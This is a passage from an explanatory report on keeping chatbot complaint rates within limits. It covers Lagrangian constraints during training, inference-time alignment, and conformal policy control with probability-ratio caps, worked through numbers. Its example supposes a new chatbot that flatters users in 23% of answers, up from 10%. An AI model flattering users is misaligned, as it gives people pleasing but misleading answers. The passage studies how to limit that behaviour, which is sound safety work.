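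Such a test takes too long to run at every training step. A company could instead use the multiplier during training to enforce a limit on the complaints that a cost model predicts. After each A/B test, engineers would compare the prediction with the actual complaint rate and adjust the limit. If a model with one predicted complaint per 1,000 conversations gets 1.3 from real users, the next run could aim for a prediction of about 0.8. This only works if the prediction error stays roughly the same, but training can change that error.

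*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the tradeoff between reward and cost while the model writes each answer, without changing its weights. A similar approach could let a company respond to a rise in complaints without retraining the model.

Records of how users reacted to the current model can also help to screen a new one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, weight each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the new model is to give the same answer:

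$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{harm}]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\times\text{harm}\right]$$

Suppose the old chatbot flatters users in 10% of its answers and a new one in 23%. Users complain about 4% of flattering answers and 1% of plain ones, so the expected complaint rate rises from 1.3% to 1.7%. If the company accepts at most 1.5%, it can cap the ratio of new to old probabilities so that no answer becomes much more likely than before. A cap of 1.5 reduces flattery to about 16% of answers and the complaint rate to just under 1.5%.

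Prinster and colleagues start from the safe model and loosen the cap only while every setting tried so far stays within the limit, with an extra allowance for error. This guards against the winner's curse: if you try many caps and take the loosest one that looked safe, it may have looked safe only by chance. They proved that the method controls the average risk even with limited data. Their experiments covered medical questions and the design of biological molecules, but not people using a chatbot over time.

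The method works better for measuring complaints about a single answer than for measuring retention. If a user's decision to return depends on 50 answers, the company has to multiply the ratios for all 50. Even if each answer is 10% more likely under the new model, the combined weight is about 117, so a few unusual users could determine the estimate. The company would need a live test to measure retention, starting with a small group so that a bad model reaches few people.
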